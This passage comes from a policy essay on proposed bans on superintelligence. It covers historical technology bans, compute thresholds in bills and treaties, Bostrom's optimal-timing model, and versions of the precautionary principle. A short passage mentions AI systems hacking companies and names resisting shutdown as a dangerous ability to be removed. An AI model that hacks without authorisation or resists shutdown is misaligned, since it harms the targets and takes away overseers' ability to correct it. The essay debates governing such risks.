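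| Human reproductive cloning, 1998 | a cloned sheep | a few doctors and a sect | creating a cloned person | small | no confirmed case |
| Mirror life, 2026 | 10 to 30 years away | a few laboratories | US federal funding | small | too early to tell |

In a 2022 survey of technological restraint that looks beyond treaties, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or started, most of which they abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, although an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they mostly remember the weapons that were built.

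He also warns that it is hard to establish why a government dropped a project. It may have feared the risks, the project may have cost too much, or two ministries may have quarrelled. If states gave up radiological weapons without a treaty, they might have kept bombs out of orbit without one too. The lasting bans therefore show that governments can agree on such a rule in advance, but they are weaker evidence that the rule restrained them.

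### Would a ban on superintelligence last?

The most obvious thing the lasting bans have in common is low demand for the banned technology. But some of the richest companies and the American president want superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Demand for superintelligence in 2026 is more like demand for the bomber in 1907 than for the orbital bomb in 1967.

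Countries gave up little by keeping the earlier bans because they had good substitutes, such as missiles and embryo screening. The controllable tools that FLI favours might be a good enough substitute for superintelligence in medicine. But a government that believes superintelligence would give it a decisive lead over its rivals has no substitute for it.

The proposed definitions of superintelligence also leave more room for argument than the definitions of these other technologies. Chemists can determine whether a molecule is left- or right-handed, and everyone would recognise a cloned child. The laser protocol's wording would not help, because a company could build a superintelligence while training a general-purpose model and say it had not "specifically designed" one. The American policy on dangerous biology handles this better because it also covers work with a "substantial risk" of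 producing the forbidden result.

Maas identifies other conditions that have helped restraint, including long development without profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He found them weaker or missing in AI. Judging by FLI's poll, public aversion has probably grown since he wrote, but work toward superintelligence yields many products along the way. Even DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about four and five times as much training compute, respectively, as Scher and colleagues would allow for a new model, though their proposal would let people keep using existing models.

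A ban on superintelligence would also have to prevent violations more reliably than the ban on gene editing. That ban survived He Jiankui's violation because it directly affected only three children. If campaigners are right about superintelligence, one successful violation could be irreversible, as RAND fears with mirror life. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are not usually the best response to dangerous technologies, and they want inspections far more intrusive than anything in the treaties above.

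Mirror life gives supporters of a ban one reason for hope, because it shows that demand for a technology can fall. Several of the people best placed to build a mirror cell stopped wanting to after studying what it might do. But they had research grants at stake, whereas AI companies have investors, customers and rivals. Some of those companies' leaders have warned that superintelligence could be catastrophic but are still trying to build it.

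## What does it cost to restrict something nobody can yet build?

The older bans were a small burden, and supporters of a ban on superintelligence can argue that theirs would be too. If superintelligence is impossible, a law against it deprives no one of anything, and if it is possible, the danger is real and the law is needed. A parliament could therefore pass the law without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

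Campaigners tend to make this point less formally, by promising that few people would miss anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, want a worldwide ban on research that leads towards superintelligence. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that most people "won’t even feel the effects", and that ChatGPT just "wouldn’t change quite so often".

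The dilemma doesn't show that a ban is needed, because a technology can be possible without being dangerous enough to prohibit. Supporters also need the same law to be effective without imposing a burden. A ban on the end product imposes almost no burden if superintelligence is impossible. But if superintelligence is possible, nobody breaks the ban until they have built one, and campaigners think that would be too late to enforce it. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, therefore want governments to stop training well before then. That requires limits on precursors, which restrict things people can already do.

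| | If superintelligence is impossible | If superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| End-product ban alone | costs almost nothing and achieves nothing | costs little at first, but may act too late |
| Precursor limits | cost whatever useful work they stop, for no gain in safety from superintelligence | cost the same, but may prevent a catastrophe |

Even a ban on something impossible can do harm. In 1404 the English Parliament made it a felony to "multiply" gold or silver by alchemy, apparently for fear that somebody would succeed, though nobody could. Parliament repealed the law in 1689, after lobbying by the chemist Robert Boyle. According to the repealing Act, people skilled in refining metals were afraid to work in England and had taken their trade abroad. Supporters of the repeal may have exaggerated this, but a refiner extracting silver from ore could easily have looked like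 an alchemist making it.

AI developers could be in a similar position if their next model might count as superintelligence under one reading of the American bill. Because the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, their lawyers would probably tell them to stay well below the bill's threshold, so the ban would also deter work that it does not forbid.

### Where existing models fall

The compute thresholds in current laws and proposals differ by up to a factor of 10,000, and the two in MIRI's draft treaty are the lowest. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill reportedly starts at 10^25 operations, but Sanders and Casar give no figure in their summary. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 only to identify general-purpose models that are subject to extra duties. Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act*, a US bill from July 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The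 2025 Senate bill uses the same number for its testing programme and, according to LegisLetter, counts publishing an open-source model as deploying it.

| Limit (operations) | Where it comes from | What it would trigger | Examples of models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | approval and monitoring of new training | GPT-3 (3 × 10^23) |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | a ban on new training | Evo 2 (2 × 10^24), DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24), gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24) |
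| 10^25 | reports of the Sanders–Casar bill | a pause until safety rules exist | GPT-4 (2 × 10^25), Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) |
| 10^26 | Office of Rep. Trahan, LegisLetter | safety or testing duties | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) |

Every model in the table also exceeds the limits in the rows above it. The figures are estimates by developers or outside researchers. Leading companies seldom publish theirs, so most of the newest models are missing. The research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025.

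GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 20 times as much compute to train as the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow for a new model. The treaty would not return AI to its 2022 level, because people could keep using existing models and developers now get far more from each operation. DeepSeek-R1 is better at mathematics and programming than the original GPT-4, though it took about a fifth of the compute. But the limit is far below the compute that companies now routinely use, so it would stop real work whether or not superintelligence is possible.

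The lower limit would also affect small projects. A week's run on sixteen H100 chips is enough to reach it and would cost roughly $8,000 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. A university department could afford that but would need approval from the treaty's authorities for anything larger.

In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) made a related objection to proposals for government licences to train advanced models. He argued that large companies can handle the paperwork, while small firms and open-source developers would struggle to compete. He thought measures aimed only at speculative superintelligence were especially likely to have "steep costs in exchange for minimal benefits".

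### What people would go without

Supporters reply that a ban can leave most useful AI alone. Yudkowsky and Soares would keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and they favour exemptions for medical AI with proper oversight that avoids "dangerous generality". Scher and colleagues also want explicit exemptions for safe AI with a specific application.

Some of those exemptions would be easy to grant. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute trained on DNA sequences, used about twice the compute that the draft treaty would allow, but a regulator could exempt it because it only does biology. General models are harder to exempt because the same model that helps a doctor also writes software and may help design its successor. Under a worldwide halt on the draft's terms, developers could not lawfully train new frontier models of this kind, however useful doctors found them.

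Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people would miss out on AI that is smarter than today's but still safe, but answer that society "is mostly not clamoring for those developments". That may be true, but people seldom ask for an invention before they have seen it, so the lack of demand is weak evidence of what they would lose. It does support the narrower claim that few people would feel worse off than they are now.

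Scher and colleagues are more open about the downsides, saying their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these losses because they think superintelligence might kill everyone. If superintelligence is impossible, the only benefit of the halt would be any reduction in more ordinary dangers, such as mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful models.

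### Inspectors, researchers and the way out

A compute limit is of little use unless somebody can check that it is being followed. The draft treaty would have intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, informers and surprise inspections. Voluntary registration would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some chips. Until engineers build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips, inspectors would need continued physical access to them. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

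The research limits would require checks too, including interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues call these measures non-invasive, but the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills might find them invasive. The inspections could also expose trade and military secrets.

In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call such a ban a "drop in the bucket" compared with everything else that governments regulate. They argue that it need not be intrusive today, because frontier AI still requires many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Enforcement could become much more intrusive if people could one day develop advanced AI on a laptop. That seems right for the general public. But it is a reason to limit chips and algorithms early, which would put the intrusion on researchers and data centres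 instead of laptop owners.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the new surveillance powers, but they consider superintelligence the greater threat to freedom because it might give one to ten people unrivalled power. Their argument depends on superintelligence being possible. If it isn't, the surveillance powers would protect nobody from that danger.

The draft also does not explain how the restrictions would end if superintelligence turned out to be impossible. The possible conditions for lifting them include a research field with years of success at making AI safe, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. None of these is a finding that superintelligence cannot be built. Researchers could hardly prove that a method works on something that cannot exist, so the halt might continue for as long as governments believed in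 the danger. Negotiators could fix this by adding a scheduled review of whether superintelligence still looked feasible.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think many rules do more harm than good. They believe the US Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by stopping dangerous ones, and that regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry. They mention these cases to show that governments can slow a technology down, but the cases also show how long a harmful restriction can last.

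Some of the proposed powers would be useful even if superintelligence were never built. The department that Sanders and Casar propose would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as unauthorised hacking or resisting shutdown. AI systems have already hacked other companies, so the case for this work does not depend on any forecast. The department's last listed duty, supervising the destruction of superintelligence, would cost nothing until a superintelligence existed.

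### Does superintelligence crowd out other problems?

O'Shaughnessy's main worry was that superintelligence would use up too much of legislators' limited time, money and political capital. He pointed to the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023, which covered only models more powerful than any then available. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also told Congress that his proposed licences were "not for what these models are capable of today". O'Shaughnessy thought this had won Altman praise for his candour while letting him avoid hard questions about privacy and copyright.

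O'Shaughnessy also argued that fear of superintelligence turns AI into a matter of national security. Officials then discuss it in forums such as the National Security Council, which civil-rights groups can't easily access.

His examples show that a company can use distant dangers to change the subject, but not how often this happens. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments leave O'Shaughnessy's claim about lawmakers largely untested, because voters can worry about several problems at once even when a legislative committee doesn't have time to address them all.

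The bills of 2026 don't fit his account well. Sanders and Casar defend theirs by citing what AI systems have already done, and the wish to ban superintelligence has brought more attention to hacking by current systems. Privacy and copyright may still get less attention.

### Tennessee bans the chemtrails

Tennessee shows what can happen when a legislature acts against an imaginary practice. Believers in "chemtrails" think the white trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to poison the atmosphere. In *A Tennessee bill doesn't prove chemtrails are real*, the fact-checking site PolitiFact explains that scientists and several government agencies have found no such programme.

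The law, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 709* (2024), prohibits anyone in the state from releasing substances into the air "with the express purpose" of changing the temperature, the weather or the strength of sunlight. It doesn't mention chemtrails. Its preamble says the federal government "may conduct geoengineering experiments" by dispersing chemicals in the air. The state Senate passed it by 25 to 6 and the House by 70 to 22, according to State Affairs' *Clear skies ahead?*. Supporters cited a White House report on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, though the report said there were no plans for a comprehensive research programme.

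Chemtrails don't exist, so banning them does no harm. But the bill's wording also covers cloud seeding, in which operators release particles such as silver iodide to encourage rain or snow. Opponents warned of this before the bill passed, and the final text contains no exemption. The bill would also prevent outdoor experiments with reflecting sunlight, a subject of scientific interest.

After two legislators asked about enforcement, the state's attorney general concluded that Tennessee could probably enforce the law against people working from the ground (Ezel, *TN Opinion No. 25-06*, 2025). Offenders risk criminal fines of up to $10,000 a day and civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day. Federal law may prevent enforcement in the air, and it expressly bars states from setting their own emission standards for aircraft engines, which produce the trails that frightened people. The law is therefore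 harder to enforce against the trails its supporters feared than against cloud seeding from the ground, which many states have used for decades.

Tennessee probably lost little directly from its ban, because it was not among the nine states that federal auditors listed in 2024 as using cloud seeding. A dry state would have more to lose. Serrano reports in *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law* that more than a dozen states were advancing similar bills by April 2025. The Louisiana Legislature exempted fire retardants and crop spraying below 1,000 feet from its version, presumably to protect firefighting and farming.

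Passing a law did not calm the fear either. Florida's attorney general told airports to comply with a similar law and suggested that weather modification might have contributed to deadly floods in Texas, Orlando Weekly reported. Meteorologists rejected that idea. Monty Fritts, the House sponsor of Tennessee's law, ran for governor. In *The Struggle Against Weather Modifcation and Geoengineering in Tennessee*, his campaign complained that a Senate committee had blocked a stronger bill and promised to make the issue one of his ten priorities.

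Superintelligence differs from chemtrails in that several companies openly say they are trying to build it. But the Tennessee law is a good test of the claim that banning something unreal imposes no burden. The burden was small because the state had little cloud seeding and because the words "express purpose" exclude power stations and factories that affect the weather by accident. A law on AI would apply to an industry with hundreds of millions of customers. If it also used a purpose test, it would cover companies that advertise superintelligence as their goal but not those that build the same models without saying so.

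### The lives that delay might cost

All of these costs could arise even if superintelligence were impossible. If it is possible, a ban might also prevent it from saving lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure most of what kills them.

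His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies an average of 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the promise of rejuvenation. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

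A government can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

and if the result is negative, the best time is now. With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and a starting risk of 50%, the formula recommends waiting 9.4 years if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. By then the risk of killing everyone would be about 19%. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 3.9 years, because most of the gains come quickly. If it removes only 1% a year, the formula says to launch at once, because waiting buys too little safety.

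Bostrom adds many refinements, including a preference for earlier benefits and an aversion to gambling with one's life. In several versions, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers would learn most about safety once they had the real system to study. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ban on precursors would do nearly the opposite, stopping development long before AGI.

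Bostrom's model makes waiting look worse than it is because it assumes a constant death rate. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, it has 2.5% of them die every year from the start, or about 205 million. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, about 0.76% of the population, because most people alive today are fairly young. With that lower rate, the same formula gives an optimal wait of 20 years instead of 9.4. The best answer is probably in between, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

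In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work, objects that Bostrom's model counts only people who are already alive. Human extinction would also prevent every later generation, which was a central concern of Bostrom's earlier writing. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a life of a thousand years. He cites no survey for this, but he doesn't need one for his point about consent, which Bostrom doesn't discuss. Häggström thinks nobody should take such a gamble with everyone's lives unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

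The model also treats a launch that would certainly kill half of humanity the same as one with a 50% chance of killing everyone, because its risk figure can also mean the expected share of people who die, according to a footnote. Many people would regard the first as mass murder, however long the survivors lived.

Bostrom claims less than some of his critics suggest. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, though it may be one component of a more plausible view. He also writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström replies that a thinker is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if politicians might take it literally.

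The paper's list of ways a pause could go wrong is more directly relevant to whether a prohibition would be premature. People might decide that an early pause had been pointless and refuse a later one when they needed it. Research might move to less cooperative countries or into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, making progress explosive once it ended. A temporary pause might become a permanent ban. Bostrom calls these possibilities plausible but does not estimate how likely they are.

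How many people would die because of a ban depends on when superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Suppose someone would have launched one in 2060. If a parliament banned only the end product now and repealed the ban in 2050, the ban would have delayed nothing, so by Bostrom's reckoning nobody would have died because of it. Limits on research and training over those years could still have pushed the date back. If the launch would have come in 2030 and gone well, each further year of prohibition could mean up to 62 million more deaths. But a launch that early might also have gone badly, in which case the ban might have saved everyone.

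## Does the precautionary principle justify such a ban?

Using Bostrom's formula requires estimating the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and nobody can do that with much confidence. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such decisions, under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to leave a serious danger unaddressed. Some of these rules require very little of a government, while others would stop almost any new activity, so whether the principle supports a ban depends on which rule is meant.

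### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It says that when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't specify what to do. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a company that takes no precautions still complies if it gives a reason other than uncertainty.

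The Declaration concerns the environment, but the same reasoning could apply to AI. By that reasoning, an unproven danger can still deserve a response, which would answer Daniel Castro's complaint that many of the worst risks "remain speculative". But the response has to be cost-effective, so his complaint about lost benefits would still apply.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof to the people who propose an activity, who must show that it is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes one such version in full, a statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on in 1998 at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not.

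The legal scholar Richard Stewart sorted these rules into four types, which Sunstein describes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The last column of the table shows what each type might mean for AI.

| Version | Rule | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | uncertainty about a serious danger does not prevent regulation | legislators may act before anyone proves the danger |
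| Margin of safety | keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | a compute limit well below the level that worries experts |
| Best available technology | use the best protection available, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | the strongest known containment and testing for every frontier model |
| Prohibitory | forbid the activity, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe |

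The Statement on Superintelligence most resembles the prohibitory version. It is slightly less demanding, because scientists could agree that something "will be done safely" and still accept a small risk. It would impose the ban without a scientific consensus that superintelligence is dangerous, but would lift it only with a consensus that superintelligence is safe. It also requires public buy-in, which is not in Stewart's list, though the Wingspread group also wanted decisions to be democratic. The permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill is stricter than any of the four versions, because even proof of safety would not end it.

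The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri observes that reversing the burden of proof gives companies a reason to study a product's dangers, because they can't sell it until they show that it is safe. If the public has to prove harm, companies may prefer not to know about them. This matters for AI because the companies hold most of the evidence. But a developer can't test a superintelligence before building one, so a strict enough burden would be impossible to meet.

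### The presumption of innocence

Adam Thierer objects in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) that nearly all versions of the precautionary principle treat innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". He prefers "permissionless innovation" and, according to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat.

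ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defends a similar "innovation principle". ITIF argues that the great majority of innovations help people and carry modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and step in case by case where markets, courts and existing laws won't be enough. Its examples of needless caution include a New Jersey town's 1982 ban on wearing a Walkman while crossing the street, and San Francisco's temporary ban on delivery robots on most of its pavements.

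These are good examples of silly rules, but they concern products that could do only limited damage. ITIF accepts that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, "because the risk of getting it wrong can be catastrophic". Its disagreement with campaigners is therefore about whether superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, as a reactor could, or only limited damage, like a Walkman. In 2019 ITIF supported its view with a remark by Max Versace, the head of a robotics company, that an AI scientist was as likely to build Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, as someone was to build the space station from Lego by accident. That comparison is less convincing now because several companies are trying to build superintelligence on purpose, though they may fail.

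The courtroom metaphor is also weaker than it sounds. Courts presume defendants innocent because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong. Postponing a product doesn't punish an innocent person, though the people who would have used it may suffer a real loss. Governments already require proof of safety before anyone can sell a new medicine or fly passengers in a new airliner.

### Danger in every direction

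Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, accepts the weak version of the principle, which he calls a truism. He objects to a rule that requires regulation whenever something poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He says this rule gives governments no direction, because regulating and not regulating both create risks, and the rule forbids both.

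One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the cost had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had then dug private wells containing even more arsenic. A government could therefore have defended either limit as the cautious choice.

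Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, trust nature more than technology, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Films about killer robots probably make an AI takeover easier to imagine than a cure delayed by ten years.

A ban on superintelligence carries risks too. It might delay treatments, push research into countries that take less care, or give governments surveillance powers that they abuse. Supporters therefore can't claim that a ban is simply the cautious choice, but that doesn't mean the risks on each side are equal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein's argument works only if any risk triggers the precautionary principle and if the dangers of acting and not acting are usually about the same size. Most versions of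 the principle apply only to severe dangers, and Hansen and Tickner's search for false alarms suggests that needless regulation has been less common than failure to regulate real dangers.

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson raised a different problem for a "catastrophe principle", on which the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to require precautions. He objected that the precautions might cause a catastrophe too. Turner and Hartzell explain that his objection is modeled on a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that the possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God, and his critics answered that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason.

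If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, the catastrophe principle forbids both building superintelligence and banning it. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but a ban might leave everyone to die in a 2045 pandemic that only a superintelligence could have stopped. A supporter of the ban could reply that the superintelligence might have designed the virus. That is also possible, but it doesn't rule out a pandemic that the ban leaves us unable to stop.

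The two extinction scenarios are not equally supported by evidence. Pandemics have happened many times, so the critic's scenario, in which a ban blocks the superintelligence that would have stopped one, has a firmer basis than a scenario that starts with a machine nobody has built. But the critic's scenario also requires that machine, and requires it to follow instructions. It also requires a disease that could kill everyone and that vaccines, quarantine and specialised medical AI could not stop. The critic has a better case with an ordinary pandemic that kills millions. The harm from the ban would then be large but short of extinction, so it would no longer cancel out the extinction risk from superintelligence.

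In *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, Franklin similarly writes that philosophers in general enjoy inventing gods with strange motives, a luxury that people who analyse risks at nuclear power plants don't have. But legislators can't dismiss far-fetched stories about superintelligence as easily as those analysts can dismiss theirs, because they have nothing like the analysts' records of failed valves and pumps.

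Requiring evidence raises what Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. If the principle requires very little evidence, Manson's objection defeats it, but if it requires a lot, it no longer applies to the uncertain cases people wanted it for. Turner and Hartzell also note that "precautionary measure" can mean giving up an activity, making an accident less likely, limiting the damage or repairing it afterwards. Extinction would leave nobody to repair anything, but a ban is only one of the three remaining options.

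Some philosophers think no precise version of the precautionary principle can work. Martin Peterson claims to have proved that every serious formulation conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice. Randall replies that the proof assumes people can at least rank outcomes by likelihood, which they often can't do in the cases that call for precaution. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends Peterson's results to such cases, which weakens Randall's reply. Even so, a legislator can reject the principle as a formal rule and still think a particular danger calls for precaution.

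### What caution has cost

Golden Rice is the standard example of harmful precaution. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues announced that they had modified rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim estimated in 2006 that the rice could save about 5,500 to 40,000 lives a year in India. They combined health statistics with surveys of what families eat. The range is wide because they had to assume how many people would switch to the rice and how much beta-carotene would survive storage and cooking.

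In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that a decade's delay in introducing Golden Rice in India had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life. They calculated that the delay would make sense only if the rice had unmeasured costs of at least $199 million a year. They assume the rice was available from the early 2000s, which critics dispute. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argue that the main obstacle was breeding, since the rice yielded less than the ordinary variety in Philippine field trials. Potrykus has blamed regulation for making the breeding so slow. The 1.4 million figure is therefore a fair estimate of what an earlier success would have been worth, but nobody knows how much of the delay was due to precaution.

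The Philippines approved the rice for commercial growing in 2021. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals applied the strong version of the precautionary principle, revoking the permit until the developers proved that the rice was safe. According to LSE's *Risky Business*, an earlier Philippine ruling was the first anywhere to make the principle a decisive reason for stopping genetically modified crops, and scientists attacked that ruling as "anti-science".

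After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose by up to 38% in some regions and much less in others, depending on how much each had relied on nuclear power. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) used these differences to estimate the effect of higher prices on electricity use and on deaths in very cold weather. They attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. For comparison, they cited 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation and a projection of about 130 from radiation.

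Their data cover 21 cities with 28% of the population, so the national total would be near 4,600 if the rest of the country responded the same way. But the estimate can't include any accidents that the shutdown prevented, and after Fukushima a second accident was a plausible worry. Researchers also disagree about how the shutdown killed people. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka blame the government's campaigns to save electricity more than the prices, and find the extra deaths mainly on very hot days, when people left their air conditioning off.

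The Japanese study counts against ITIF's use of nuclear power as the case where precaution makes sense, because a technology that can cause catastrophe may still save lives on balance. It counts less against a narrow ban on superintelligence, because Japan gave up power stations that people already relied on, while superintelligence does not yet exist. Limits on training general-purpose models are closer to the Japanese case, since they would withhold improvements to tools that hospitals and laboratories already use.

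### When to plan for the worst

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes on climate change, tried to say when strong precaution is reasonable. He began with maximin, the rule that tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is far too timid, since it would keep everyone indoors. In 2006 Gardiner therefore limited it to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

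1. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of the outcomes, or estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Superintelligence seems to meet the condition about likelihoods. People publish probabilities of catastrophe, but they have no past cases to base them on, and even forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive differ by decades.

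It is much less clear that people care little about the gains, since someone with an incurable disease may care about them more than anything. Bostrom's figures for the average person's remaining years of life show how much depends on whether people care about the gains.

| Option | Years if a launch would go well | Years if it would kill everyone | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
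| Ban | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |
| Launch | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Maximin favors the ban, because 40 years is better than none. Minimax regret, another cautious rule, measures how far each result falls short of the best that people could have had in the same circumstances, and favors the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. A ban could leave people 1,360 years short and a launch only 40, so this rule favors the launch. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as an account of precaution because it gives weight to lost benefits, while Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcome.

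Extinction would be a far greater loss if we counted later generations, as Häggström does. Jonathan Aldred offers a second way to defend maximin. He takes Gardiner's condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. Many people see human extinction that way, but anyone who would accept a small risk of it to save a dying child does not.

Extinction is plainly an unacceptable outcome. But that condition also requires a ban to guarantee an acceptable minimum, which is harder to meet because a ban doesn't guarantee much. If two nuclear powers tried to enforce a halt against a third, the worst outcome might be a nuclear war. A country that only forbade its own companies to build superintelligence would avoid that risk, but it couldn't guarantee that nobody else would build one.

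Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, proposed a similar rule in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which he called the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". If regulators can't assign probabilities to outcomes and one of them would be catastrophic, they may reasonably try to avoid the worst case. But they must still consider the cost, prefer cheaper methods, and make sure that the precaution doesn't create a comparable catastrophe. Sunstein could therefore support a ban on superintelligence if it met those conditions.

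*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture what careful people do, citing the many different safe practices that sailors and pilots follow in navigation. That may be right about precaution in general, but Gardiner's list is still useful here because it shows that the two sides disagree mostly over whether the danger is realistic.

### From "if" to "then"

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that the danger is real because the scientists who know the technology best say so. He writes that the Manhattan Project's physicists calculated that a bomb would almost certainly not ignite the atmosphere, whereas today's leading AI scientists say there is "no technical means in sight" for controlling AI systems more intelligent than we are.

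The two cases aren't quite opposites, because the physicists had calculated how likely the disaster was, while Browne's scientists report that they lack a method of control. That is alarming if superintelligence is coming, but it doesn't show that it is coming or what it would do if uncontrolled.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described this kind of mistake in 2007, when he criticised ethicists for worrying about remote uses of nanotechnology. They would begin with an "if", such as the possibility that implants might one day connect brains to computers, and move on to a "then" about the urgent problems that would follow, and readers would forget that the "if" was a guess. Nordmann thought ethical attention was scarce and that this wasted it on imaginary futures while real products went unexamined. Browne's article has something of this fault. It says that companies "are continuing to develop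 superintelligent AI", which implies that they already know how to make it.

Sceptics also take a shortcut when they assume that superintelligence will never exist because it does not exist now. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* says that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist", but the history of bans on orbital weapons and human cloning contradicts this. The article also notes that runaway machines are a staple of science fiction, but so were Moon landings before they happened. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport claims more specifically that Anthropic and OpenAI are "not able to create superintelligent AI". If he is right, the danger is not realistic for now, but other companies or later methods might succeed.

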